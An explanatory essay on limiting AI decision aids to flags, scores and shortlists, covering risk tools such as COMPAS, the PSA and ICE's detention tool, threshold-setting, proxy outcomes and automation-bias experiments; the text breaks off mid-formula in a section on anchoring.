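# Limiting AI to flags, scores and shortlists to keep humans responsible for judgment

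## What is a coarse AI output, and why would anyone choose one?

Many AI systems inform decisions about people without making them. The system rates a defendant, a brain scan or a loan application, and a judge, a radiologist or a loan officer then decides what to do. Some of these systems give only a yes/no flag, a colour, a number or a few names picked from a long list. Such an output is coarse when it deliberately carries less information than the system could supply. Defenders of coarse outputs expect that a person who receives only a number will still have to think the case through, and can fairly be held responsible for the result. Critics expect the person to follow the number and then take the blame for it.

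The sentencing of Eric Loomis in Wisconsin shows the arrangement in practice. Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, but denied involvement in the drive-by shooting behind the original charges. The sentencing judge received a report that included an assessment from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 opinion, in FindLaw's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, the assessment showed three bars, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending, each on a scale of one to ten, and rated Loomis high risk on all three. Northpointe, the developer, kept the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence, but held that a risk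 score cannot be the determinative factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community.

Secrecy around COMPAS protected a business, but other tools are coarse for reasons closer to the hope of keeping judges in charge. One is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which American courts use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. According to *How the PSA Works*, by APPR, the organisation that supports courts in using the tool, the PSA adds up points for nine factors, such as age at arrest, a pending charge and past failures to appear. It converts the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing a court date and one for a new arrest, plus a flag for violent arrest. All defendants, however varied their histories, therefore fall into at most 72 combinations (six times six times two). Judges do get some explanation of the scores, because APPR's *Responsible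 Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) requires every report to show the person's result on each factor, and APPR publishes the points each factor carries.

### From a flag to a drafted decision

Coarseness comes in degrees. The table runs roughly from the barest output to the fullest, with a loan officer's work as the example throughout.

| Output | What the loan officer might receive | Stage of automation |
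|---|---|---|
| Flag | "Above the risk threshold" | Analysis |
| Band | Green, amber or red | Analysis |
| Score | 62% likely to repay | Analysis |
| Shortlist | Ten applications out of 300, unordered | Selection, in part |
| Ranked list | The same ten, strongest first | Selection, in part |
| Recommendation | "Decline" | Selection |
| Recommendation with reasons | "Decline: debts exceed half of income" | Selection |
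| Drafted decision | A refusal letter that lacks only a signature | Selection, one step from action |

The right-hand column follows *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For selection, the paper uses a ten-step scale. At step three the machine narrows the options to a few, at step four it suggests one, and at step five it acts on its suggestion once a person approves. A designer who chooses a coarse score plans to automate the analysis and leave the selection to a person.

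Institutions can undo that plan without changing the software. Once an agency ties a score to a default action, the score works as a recommendation, still without an explanation. Courts that adopt the PSA must first write a Release Conditions Matrix, a local policy that matches scores to conditions of release. A flyer for Fresno County, California, which draws on material from APPR, pairs a 1 for court appearance and a 2 for new arrests with "release on recognizance", meaning release on a promise to return. APPR advises that a matrix should never include detention.

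Outputs can also affect the acquisition stage by changing what people look at first. US device rules define a class of radiology software that alerts clinicians to an urgent scan and does almost nothing else. Under the regulation, as reproduced by FindLaw, the software does not mark or highlight any place in the image or remove any case from the reading queue. *Product Classification*, from the regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), likewise says that the software gives no information from the image analysis beyond triage and notification. The coarseness is part of the product's legal definition. Someone still has to set the threshold, the score at which a flag appears, and that choice helps determine which scans are flagged before any radiologist opens them.

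### The case for a bare output

The most developed argument for having an AI output only a number comes from economics. *Prediction Machines* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) distinguishes prediction, which fills in missing information, from judgment, which means working out what each outcome is worth. The book points out that knowing the chance of rain is little use to someone who does not know how much they hate carrying an umbrella. Because the two are separable, a machine can supply the prediction and a person the judgment.

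In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the same economists modeled this as a choice between a safe action, which yields S, and a risky one, which yields R in good conditions and r in bad ones, where R > S > r. Good and bad conditions are equally likely, and the average of R and r is below S, so a decision-maker without further information chooses the safe action. A prediction reveals the true conditions with probability e. The expected payoff is then e(½R + ½S) + (1 − e)S, which rises with e.

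Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that a safe action yields S = 50, while a risky one yields R = 80 in good conditions and r = 0 in bad conditions, which are equally likely. Without a prediction, the risky action averages 40, so the decision-maker chooses the safe one. A perfect prediction raises the expected payoff to 65, because the decision-maker can take the risk only in good conditions. But suppose the risky action sometimes has a hidden drawback that lowers its payoff by 40, and only a person can spot it. The action would then yield only 40 in good conditions, so a person who spots the drawback should choose the safe action even when the prediction is good. Agrawal and colleagues prove that better prediction makes the skill of spotting hidden drawbacks more valuable and the skill of spotting hidden opportunities less valuable. As the machine improves, the person's useful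 work therefore shifts towards finding reasons to reject promising cases.

The argument suits courts well because a PSA score estimates how likely someone is to miss a hearing, but that estimate can't determine how much risk justifies restricting a person's freedom. The Wisconsin court made a similar point about sentencing, which also serves retribution and deterrence, and a forecast of reoffending has little bearing on either.

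In 2018 Agrawal and colleagues treated judgment as uniquely human because no machine could work out how much each outcome was worth, an assumption that is now dated. They left open what would happen once AI learned to predict human judgment. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) already discusses software that creates a treatment plan from a patient's diagnosis, other illnesses and preferences, for a clinician to revise and finalise. Designers who limit AI to a score today therefore mostly do so by choice.

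One reason to choose a coarse output is to limit the AI's power to persuade. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report* that in experiments on influence, AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content. A fluent justification for a wrong answer may therefore convince the person meant to catch the error, whereas a bare number comes with no justification. But these experiments studied influence in general, so they are only indirect evidence about decision aids. The words "high risk" beside a defendant's name can also sway a decision, so the danger in explanations doesn't show that numbers are safe.

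A bare output also leaves the person to supply the rationale. Wisconsin judges abuse their discretion if they sentence "without the underpinnings of an explained judicial reasoning process", and three bars on a chart contain no reasoning to copy. This is probably the most attractive part of the case for coarseness, since people who must give reasons must also have some. But a judge can get around this by citing the output itself as a reason, and the judge in Loomis gave the risk assessment as one of the reasons for the sentence.

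Some designers coarsen an output for nearly the opposite purpose, which is to influence what people decide. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) define coarsening as dividing a signal into fewer cells at chosen thresholds, and give the example of a dental platform that shows disease risk in three colours instead of raw probabilities. They start from the premise that people misread probabilities. Suppose a loan officer should approve any applicant who is more likely than not to repay, but hesitates at 55% and approves readily at 80%. If the screen shows only "above 50%", the officer cannot tell the two applicants apart and approves both. The officer still makes the final decision, but the design steers it towards the one a perfect reasoner would make.

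That plan is sound if the officer has no residual information, meaning knowledge of the case that the system's output does not already reflect. Dreyfuss and Hoong designed their experiment to meet this condition. If the officer does know something extra, the merged signal hides whether the system's estimate was, say, 55% or 80%. The officer needs to know which it was, because a modest piece of bad news should change a decision based on 55% but not one based on 80%.

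### The case against

Opponents of coarse outputs hold that a person cannot check an output that comes without reasons, and so can only obey it or ignore it. Loomis made a version of this argument about his COMPAS risk assessment. He said he was the person best placed to refute it but could not do so from a bar chart. His expert witness testified that the court did not even know whether COMPAS had compared him with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that the report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, which he could verify, and that he was free to argue from other facts that the scores were wrong. Verifying the answers would let him correct a false entry, but not challenge how COMPAS weighted the answers.

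Congress sided with the objectors on one class of medical software. Decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, it is intended to let clinicians "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them. By contrast, American law defines the radiology alert as an output that comes without reasons.

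The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. A radiologist reads the scan whether or not the software flags it, and so can check the flag against the image. The manufacturer must also supply test results, including accuracy overall and by patient group, which help the radiologist judge how far to trust a flag in general. Someone who can examine the thing itself, or who knows how often the output is wrong, can weigh the output as one piece of evidence instead of having to obey or ignore it. The objection is strongest against predictions of future conduct whose error rate is unknown. Loomis's judge had such a prediction, since a future crime could not be inspected and Wisconsin had not yet validated COMPAS on its own population.

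Weighing a score alongside other evidence can also lead a judge to count the same facts twice. COMPAS scores rest largely on criminal history, and Loomis's judge cited both his history and the assessment. To the extent that the score repackaged the history, the judge double-counted it. A bare number makes this mistake hard to notice because it does not show which facts went into it.

Limited attention is a further problem, even for a perfectly rational person. Agrawal and colleagues extended their model to someone who oversees many kinds of decision and judges each one less well as the number grows. Such a person does best by concentrating on the cases where judgment is worth most and following the prediction in the rest, including some that the person would have decided better. The person keeps formal authority over every case, but the machine has what the economists call real authority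 over the neglected ones.

Psychologists also study a less deliberate way of handing over judgment, called automation bias, which is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than it deserves and to look less hard for contrary evidence. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report on experiments for NASA, distinguished two resulting errors. An omission error happens when people miss a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it, as when a radiologist skims an unflagged scan and overlooks a bleed. A commission error happens when people follow an automated directive or warning without checking it against other information, or even though other information contradicts it, as when a radiologist reports a bleed because of a flag although the image shows none. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, attributes both kinds of error to imperfect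 decision aids. Coarse outputs seem especially open to omission errors, since people can take the absence of a flag to mean that nothing is wrong.

### Four conditions of meaningful judgment

Both sides appeal to human judgment, and a signature at the foot of a decision does not prove that any took place. A decision made with the help of an AI output is a meaningful judgment when it meets four conditions:

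1. The person has evidence of their own about the case, beyond the output.
2. The person can depart from the output, in practice as well as on paper.
3. The person's departures track the truth: they fall mainly on cases where the output is wrong.
4. The person can state reasons for the decision, and "the score was high" is not enough.

The Loomis case meets some of these more clearly than others. The judge had a full presentence report and the facts of the offence, although part of that evidence had already gone into the score. The law did not require the judge to follow COMPAS, and the judge gave reasons. The judge later explained that the scores had only corroborated the other findings and that the sentence would have been the same without the scores. That may well be true, but there is no way to test it from a single case.

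The hardest condition to assess is whether people depart from the AI's output in the cases where it is wrong, and official guidance tends to pass over it. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with tools such as COMPAS in about 10% of cases, and encouraged them to override the computed risk where appropriate. If a tool is right in 800 of 1,000 yes/no decisions and staff override 100 at random, they will on average reverse 80 correct answers and fix 20 wrong ones, leaving 740 correct. Overrides improve on the tool only if more than half of them correct its mistakes. The override rate is 10% whether or not they do, so it cannot be used alone to judge whether overrides help.

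## What has the system already decided when a flag appears?

The people who configure the system choose what it predicts and how high an estimate must be before a flag appears. Those choices affect every case and determine which ones nobody will examine, while a person who overrides a flag changes the outcome of one case. A loan officer or a judge cannot tell from the words "above the risk threshold" what the risk is of, where the threshold lies or why someone put it there.

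### Rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant wants to know whether that person will commit another crime. No dataset records this, because many crimes are never discovered. Developers therefore train risk tools on a proxy, a recorded outcome used in place of the one they care about. The usual proxy in criminal justice is rearrest, a choice that *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) calls debatable.

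*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined how often violent crimes lead to an arrest, using incidents that police in 16 American states recorded between 2007 and 2016. On average across the states, police made an arrest in 73% of murders, 63% of aggravated assaults, 35% of robberies and 29% of rapes. The true rates are probably lower, because the data leave out unreported crimes. Arrest rates also varied by location. For simple assault, the rate was 26% in Memphis and 54% in and around Nashville.

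Suppose two released defendants, one in each city, both have a 50% chance of committing a single simple assault. At those arrest rates, the one in Memphis has a 13% chance of rearrest and the one in Nashville a 27% chance. A tool that predicted rearrest perfectly would rate the Nashville defendant about twice as risky as the Memphis defendant, although they are equally likely to offend.

It is also hard to guess whom the proxy harms. Members of racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, which police actively look for. In the violent incidents, however, police arrested 56% of White offenders and 42% of Black offenders, largely because arrest rates were lower in places where more of the offenders were Black. Fogliato and colleagues warn that tools built on arrest data can severely underestimate the risk of reoffending for some groups, such as sex offenders.

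*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) adds that parole and probation conditions affect rearrest more directly than they affect reoffending. It argues that correcting a tool for racial bias may make it worse at predicting rearrest but not at predicting crime. This is possible but hard to verify, because nobody observes the crimes directly. Judging by the arrest data, the right correction would probably also differ by offence and place.

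Some tools also merge several outcomes into one number. Partnership on AI's *Requirement 3* objects to pretrial scores that combine the risk of missing a court date with the risk of rearrest. Someone without childcare may well miss a hearing but is not much more likely to commit a crime, and a text-message reminder or a lift to court could be enough to get them there. A judge who sees only a high combined score can't tell this defendant from a dangerous one. The PSA avoids this by scoring the two risks separately.

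### Where the threshold comes from

Once a system estimates probabilities, someone must decide how high a probability deserves a flag. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the answer from the costs of the possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that a case is a true one, c_FP the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. A flag is wrong with probability 1 − p, so flagging costs (1 − p) × c_FP on average. Leaving the case unflagged costs p × c_FN on average. Flagging is the better choice, or at least no worse, when

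(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN,

which rearranges to

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 50%; if a miss is nine times as bad, it falls to 10%. A bank may therefore be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Elkan notes that standard learning methods, which aim for the most correct answers, implicitly use 50%. A developer who keeps that default has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that both mistakes are equally bad.

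*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) applies the same reasoning to ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The paper puts the share of patients who die or suffer severe harm at 95% when a cancer is missed, 15% when it is detected and 5% when surgery is needless. Detecting a cancer therefore lowers that share by 80 percentage points, 16 times the harm from needless surgery, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), about 6%. The threshold that produced the fewest errors in the paper's data was 31%.

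In the study data, 41% of patients had cancer. Per 1,000 such patients, the 31% threshold would miss about 49 cancers and raise about 90 false alarms, while the 6% threshold would miss about 8 and raise about 230. The lower threshold produces roughly 100 more mistakes in total but is clearly better if a missed cancer is counted as this much worse than a false alarm.

The calculation requires calibrated estimates, meaning that about 30 of every 100 cases rated at 30% turn out to be true. Someone must also decide whose harm counts. Wynants and colleagues note that doctors and patients value outcomes differently, and that where waiting lists are long, a false alarm also delays someone else's treatment. A single threshold for many uses hides such differences. Cancer referral guidelines often use 3%, which by Elkan's formula implies that a miss is about 32 times as harmful as a false alarm. *Is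 now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?* objects that the harm of investigation and the benefit of early treatment vary between cancers.

### The same system at two thresholds

A hypothetical system screens 10,000 cases, of which 200 are true, so the base rate, the share of all cases that are true, is 2%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, the false-positive rate is the share of other cases that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are true. The table compares two possible settings.

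| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 3% |
| True cases flagged | 180 | 120 |
| False alarms | 1,960 | 294 |
| Total flags | 2,140 | 414 |
| Precision | 8% | 29% |
| True cases missed | 20 | 80 |

The lower threshold finds 60 more true cases than the higher one but raises 1,666 more false alarms, or about 28 for each extra case found. Anyone who prefers the lower threshold is treating a miss as at least as bad as about 28 false alarms. Elkan's formula gives the same result. When a miss is 28 times as bad as a false alarm, the formula sets the threshold at about 3.5%, which is also the share of true cases among the 1,726 extra flags.

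A reviewer sees the same flag at either threshold, but the chance that it is correct is about one in twelve at the lower threshold and more than one in four at the higher. That chance can also change even if the software stays the same. If the base rate falls to 1% while sensitivity and the false-positive rate stay constant, precision at the lower threshold drops from 8% to about 4%.

*Label leakage unmasked*, an audit of autism screening models, shows how much the results depend on how bad a miss is assumed to be compared with a false alarm. When the audit weighted the two equally, the best threshold for one model was 0.48, which caught half of the true cases. When it weighted a miss as heavily as five false alarms, the best threshold for the same model was 0.14, which caught nearly all of the true cases but lowered precision from 61% to 41%.

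Institutions can let the people who will receive the flags choose the threshold. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a programme in which clinical teams see the number of alerts, the precision and the sensitivity at several thresholds, then pick one that they have the staff to handle. These teams understand the consequences of the decision, and the approach would suit sepsis alerts as well as other warnings. But a clinician who joins the ward a year later receives the alerts without having helped choose the threshold. Staffing alone can also determine the choice. A team that can review only 414 cases will end up with something like the higher threshold, however serious its members think it is to miss a case.

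### What a cut-off throws away

With a threshold of 50%, a flag separates a case rated at 49% from a practically identical one rated at 51%, and groups the 51% case with one rated at 99%. Statisticians call this grouping "binning". Wynants and colleagues point out that a woman with a 30% risk of cancer can be labelled "low risk" because the threshold is higher, even though about 30 in 100 women like her have the disease.

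The loss matters most when the person has information the system did not take into account, as with the loan officer who could not tell a 55% applicant from an 80% one. Suppose a reviewer discovers such a fact, and it is four times as likely to turn up in a false case as in a true one. By Bayes' rule, the reviewer should divide the odds that the case is true by four. A case that started at 51% falls to about 21%, but one that started at 99% falls only to about 96%. The reviewer should probably drop the first and pursue the second, but cannot tell from the flags which is which.

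Losing information this way is sometimes acceptable. Wynants and colleagues accept risk groups in emergency medicine, where nobody has time to deliberate, but prefer a continuous estimate where doctor and patient decide together. Dreyfuss and Hoong deliberately discard information to correct people's misreading of probabilities, and their loan experiment compared three thresholds for doing so.

A flagging threshold can also lead people to treat nearly identical cases differently. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) studied a system that flagged probably damaging edits on 23 language editions of Wikipedia. Because the thresholds were arbitrary, the study could estimate the effect of a flag separately from the quality of the edit. Flagged edits were more likely to be reverted, so someone whose edit scores just above a threshold is more likely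 to lose it than someone whose almost identical edit scores just below.

### The cases nobody opens

In the worked example, the lower threshold leaves 7,860 of the 10,000 cases unflagged, including 20 true cases. The higher threshold leaves 9,586 unflagged, including 80 true cases. If reviewers open only flagged cases, nobody judges the rest. The designer may have kept the output coarse so that a person would decide, but the system alone has decided that most cases need no human review.

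How serious this is depends on what else brings a case to someone's attention. Radiologists also read unflagged scans, though perhaps less carefully. Moderators of a large website don't read every post, because the site uses flags precisely when there are too many posts to read. A shortlist's length and order can have the same effect, since candidates left off it may never be reviewed.

These misses also tend to stay hidden. An organisation that follows up its flags can calculate their precision, but to estimate the system's sensitivity it must also check some unflagged cases for true ones that were missed. A random check of 500 unflagged cases would find about one true case at the lower threshold and about four at the higher. Numbers that small give only a rough estimate, so a useful audit must be much larger, and an organisation that adopted flags to save work is reluctant to do one. If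 the organisation then retrains the system on its own records and counts every unflagged case as harmless, it trains the system to ignore cases like those it missed. Arrest data have a similar defect, because offences that lead to no arrest are missing from the records used to train risk tools.

### Rewriting the immigration detention tool

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has repeatedly changed the rule behind one of its risk tools while formally leaving the final decision to its officers. The agency introduced the tool, called the Risk Classification Assessment, nationwide in January 2013. It rates an arrested immigrant's risk of flight and danger to the public as low, medium or high, and turns the two ratings into a recommendation. Originally, it could recommend release, detention with the chance of bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor. An officer who disagreed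 with the recommendation had to give reasons, and a supervisor made the final decision.

Koulish and Evans (2020) analysed 33,413 cases from the New York area in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*. They found that ICE had altered four parts of the tool: the score for each factor, the severity assigned to each offence, the cut-offs between low, medium and high, and the recommendation attached to each pair of ratings. A change to any of these could alter the outcome for thousands of people. Outsiders could not follow the changes until Koulish and Evans obtained the scoring method and published it in *Manipulating Risk* (2020).

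A February 2015 revision under President Obama stopped the tool from recommending bond. Supervisors could still legally grant it, but in New York the number of bonds fell from 559 in 3,920 cases in 2014 to one in 1,525 in 2016. In June 2017, under President Trump, ICE also removed the recommendation to release. Reuters revealed this in 2018, and ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* quotes the Department of Homeland Security as saying the change brought the tool into line with an executive order. An ICE spokesman said deportation officers always made the final decision, but the tool could no longer recommend release even for someone it rated low risk on both counts.

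A New York lawsuit, *Velesaca v. Decker*, produced figures for these low-risk people. According to the federal judge's opinion (Hellerstein, 2020), ICE detained 53% of them without bond before 6 June 2017 (465 of 874) and 96% afterwards (310 of 322). The government argued that ICE supervisors still exercised discretion in each case. Hellerstein found that ICE's New York office had probably adopted a policy of releasing almost nobody, and barred it from applying stricter practices than it had used before 6 June 2017. A 2022 settlement secured individual assessments, but Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025) records a later motion alleging that the office released one person and offered bond to none between January 2024 and February 2025.

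It is unclear how much of the rise in 2017 came from the edit to the tool, because enforcement policy had changed first and Koulish and Evans found that supervisors had already begun to reject the tool's advice. For people rated a low risk to public safety, the override rate climbed from about 15% in February 2017 to almost 40% in May, then dropped quickly once the new version stopped recommending release. ICE treated frequent overrides as a sign that the tool was working badly, which gave its designers a reason to make it agree with the staff. Overrides were supposed to check the tool, but they also helped to change it, so the low override rate that followed did not show that the new recommendations were sound.

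The edit nevertheless changed what an officer had to justify. Before June 2017, an officer who wanted to detain someone the tool had recommended for release had to write down a reason for disagreeing. After the edit, the tool no longer recommended release, so officers no longer had to give such a reason.

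## How does a flag change what people look at and believe?

A threshold determines which cases get a flag. What happens next depends on how a person responds to the flag or to its absence, an effect psychologists first measured in simulated cockpits. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students who flew a simple simulation with and without a computer that monitored the instruments for them. The figures below come from Skitka's report for NASA.

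Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone, or their aircraft passed a marked point on the map, they had to press the correct button. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid sometimes failed and that the gauges and map never did. Each student faced 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, missed six and gave a false instruction for the other six.

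Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed (41%), while students without it overlooked 0.18 of the same six (3%). Besides these omission errors, the aided students made commission errors, obeying an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions (65%), although a glance at the gauges or map would have shown that each was false. Nearly a quarter obeyed all six.

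The aid still raised the total score, as the averages show.

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 94% | 82% |
| 12 on which the aid failed | 47% | 99% |
| All 100 | 89% | 84% |

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the experiment as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits, but a designer could cite the last row in the aid's favour. However, if people kept behaving as these students did, the aid would stop helping once it failed on about a fifth of events. An average also counts every event equally, even though missing an engine fire is worse than pressing a button late.

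Overestimating the aid doesn't explain the errors, because the students who used it guessed that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds (the correlation was 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions). However, they answered that question after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had just done.

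### Failing to look

Someone who obeys a computer's false instruction may not have checked the gauge, or may have checked it and believed the computer instead. Independent evidence, the first condition of meaningful judgment, does little to help people who don't look at it.

Skitka tried to separate the two explanations by giving 200 students written scenarios. In one, a pilot hears a bang and smells smoke. The computer reports a fire in engine 1, but the gauges show that engine 2 is failing. The students learned how reliable each source was and chose which engine to shut down. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), they averaged 0.01, and the averages for scenarios about a car and a nuclear plant were also close to zero. The students showed no general preference for the computer when they could see both sources. Skitka inferred that the students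 in the flight simulation had failed to check. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the students reading the scenarios had no joystick to operate and were told the reliabilities outright.

When the computer and the gauges in the nuclear scenario disagreed about whether to shut down the reactor, students also leaned towards shutting it down, regardless of which one indicated a shutdown. A flag usually prompts people to act, so some of its influence may come from a preference for action rather than from automation.

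In a further experiment with 144 students, commission errors did not fall significantly when students had a second crew member, were told to verify every instruction, or had the word "Verify" on their screen. Teaching students about the two kinds of error cut the number of false instructions they obeyed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce their omission errors.

Making people answerable for the outcome was no more reliable. Mosier, Skitka and Heers imposed accountability on some professional pilots in simulated flights and found no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots "remembered" confirming cues that had never appeared. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, lists accountability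 among the things that affect automation bias, along with the task and the interface. The pilots' results suggest that a formal duty is a weak form of accountability, so requiring a signature may not make people more careful.

### Complying with an alarm and relying on its silence

Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means carrying on when it stays silent. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and failures to sound the alarm should reduce only reliance. For example, a smoke detector that goes off whenever someone makes toast is annoying, but its silence is still good evidence that there is no fire.

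In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this with an aid whose only output was a synthetic voice saying "one" when it detected a fault. Thirty-two students tracked a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The third group's aid caught all 40 faults but raised 32 false alarms, while the fourth group's raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 faults. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

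Students whose aid missed faults still complied with every alarm, but they stopped relying on silence and caught 95% of the faults the aid had missed. Students whose aid raised false alarms rejected about two-thirds of them, but also ignored 7% of the real ones. Their aid never missed a fault, yet even while it was silent they tracked the target worse than students with the perfect aid. They scored 2.04 on d′, a standard measure of how well people tell a signal from noise, while students with no aid scored 3.03. False alarms therefore damaged both compliance and reliance, while misses damaged only reliance. Each group had only about eight students, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

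These students caught nearly all the faults their aid missed, while the students in the flight simulation overlooked 41%. The most likely reason is that the aid in the flight simulation rarely failed, whereas these students' aid missed four faults in five. If so, a more reliable aid leaves people less prepared for the errors it still makes.

The threshold determines which of these problems an organisation gets. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, explain that a low threshold tends to produce high reliance and low compliance, because the system misses little but often raises false alarms. They note that in some air traffic control systems, well over half of the aircraft conflict warnings may be false. A low threshold chosen to avoid misses may still lead to some if people stop responding to alerts, which hospitals call alert fatigue.

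### Warnings in several colours

One remedy is to grade alarms by how likely a problem is, which Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed in 1988 but tested on only four people. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, ran a larger test in 2014, with 60 people operating a simulated chemical plant. The participants worked out orders for chemicals while an automated system checked 100 containers, 30 of them faulty. For half of the participants, the system raised 68 identical red alarms, 43% of which were correct. For the others, it divided the same 68 alerts into 16 red alarms, 88% of which were correct, and 52 yellow warnings, 29% of which were correct.

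Some participants had to decide without seeing inside the container. Those with the single alarm responded to about 70% of the alerts. Those with two colours responded to 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the yellow warnings, and made fewer wrong decisions. Other participants could press a button to inspect the container, and for them the extra colour made no difference to accuracy. Those with the single alarm inspected 92% of the flagged containers and got less of their other work done than those with two colours, who inspected the same share of the yellow warnings but only 37% of the red alarms.

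A coarse flag therefore made people less accurate when they could not check the case, and slower when they could. In this simulation, however, checking a case was quick and always gave a definite answer, which is seldom true of checking a scan or a defendant's history.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, repeated the test without an inspection button, added a version with three colours, and divided 44 students among the three systems. Students with the single alarm responded to an average of only 38 of its 68 alerts, which the researchers call a "cry wolf" effect. But students faced the same fine for a missed fault as for a needless repair. Elkan's formula puts the threshold at 50% when the fines are equal, and this alarm was right only 43% of the time. Ignoring all 68 alarms would have produced 29 errors, while obeying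 them all would have produced 39. The students' reluctance was therefore sensible under those rules, though it would be dangerous in a cancer clinic. With two colours, a student could repair only the containers with red alarms and make 17 errors, so the extra colour provided useful information.

Students with three colours made the fewest wrong decisions. They responded to all 16 red alarms, 12 of the 18 amber warnings and just one of the 34 yellow ones. They made fewer needless repairs but missed about as many faults as before. About six of the containers with yellow warnings were faulty, but the students treated yellow almost like green. Wiczorek and colleagues suspect that the students treated the four signals, including green, as only two. If so, a single alarm with a stricter threshold might have worked as well. People could likewise ignore most warnings in a band labelled "low risk".

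### When true cases are rare

People searching for something miss a larger proportion of targets as the targets become rarer. Wolfe and colleagues reported this prevalence effect in 2005, and laboratory studies have repeatedly found it since, according to *The message matters*, a 2024 study of computer aids for breast screening. The study also cites evidence that rarity is one reason expert mammographers miss cancers.

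Part of the effect is good reasoning. Suppose a suspicious patch on a scan is L times as likely to appear in a true case as in a harmless one, and let p be the base rate. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the case is true are L × p/(1 − p). Combining this with Elkan's threshold, a searcher should report the patch when

L ≥ ((1 − p)/p) × (c_FP/c_FN).

If a miss is 28 times as bad as a false alarm, L must be at least 1.75 at a base rate of 2% and about 14 at a base rate of 0.25%. Even an ideal searcher would therefore miss a larger share of true cases when they are rare.

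People also have to decide when to stop searching. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) point out in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* that people have no clear memory of where they have already looked, and that checking every item is difficult or impossible in most searches. Someone who expects to find nothing has less reason to keep looking.

Flags change these expectations by splitting cases into two groups. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, the lower threshold raises the base rate from 2% to 8% among the flagged cases and cuts it to about 0.25% among the rest. A radiologist who knows this has reason to search the unflagged scans less thoroughly, even though they include every cancer the software missed. The prevalence experiments didn't test this combination directly, but the expected result is more omission errors, even from someone who reads every scan.

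Some software also marks a suspicious spot within the image. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a 2023 study, argues that the mark draws people's attention to that area, so they search the rest of the image less. In one of its experiments, participants were also more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign mass when the image was marked incorrectly. The mark seemed to affect how they judged something they had already found, though the same laboratory has not seen this in every experiment. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed fewer cancers overall when they saw the marks only after first searching unaided.

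### A number as an anchor

A score can also pull a person's estimate towards it, an effect known as anchoring. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than ten years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

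The analysis treats the final estimate F as a mixture of the expert's first estimate I and the AI's estimate A:

F = (1 − w) × I + w × A,

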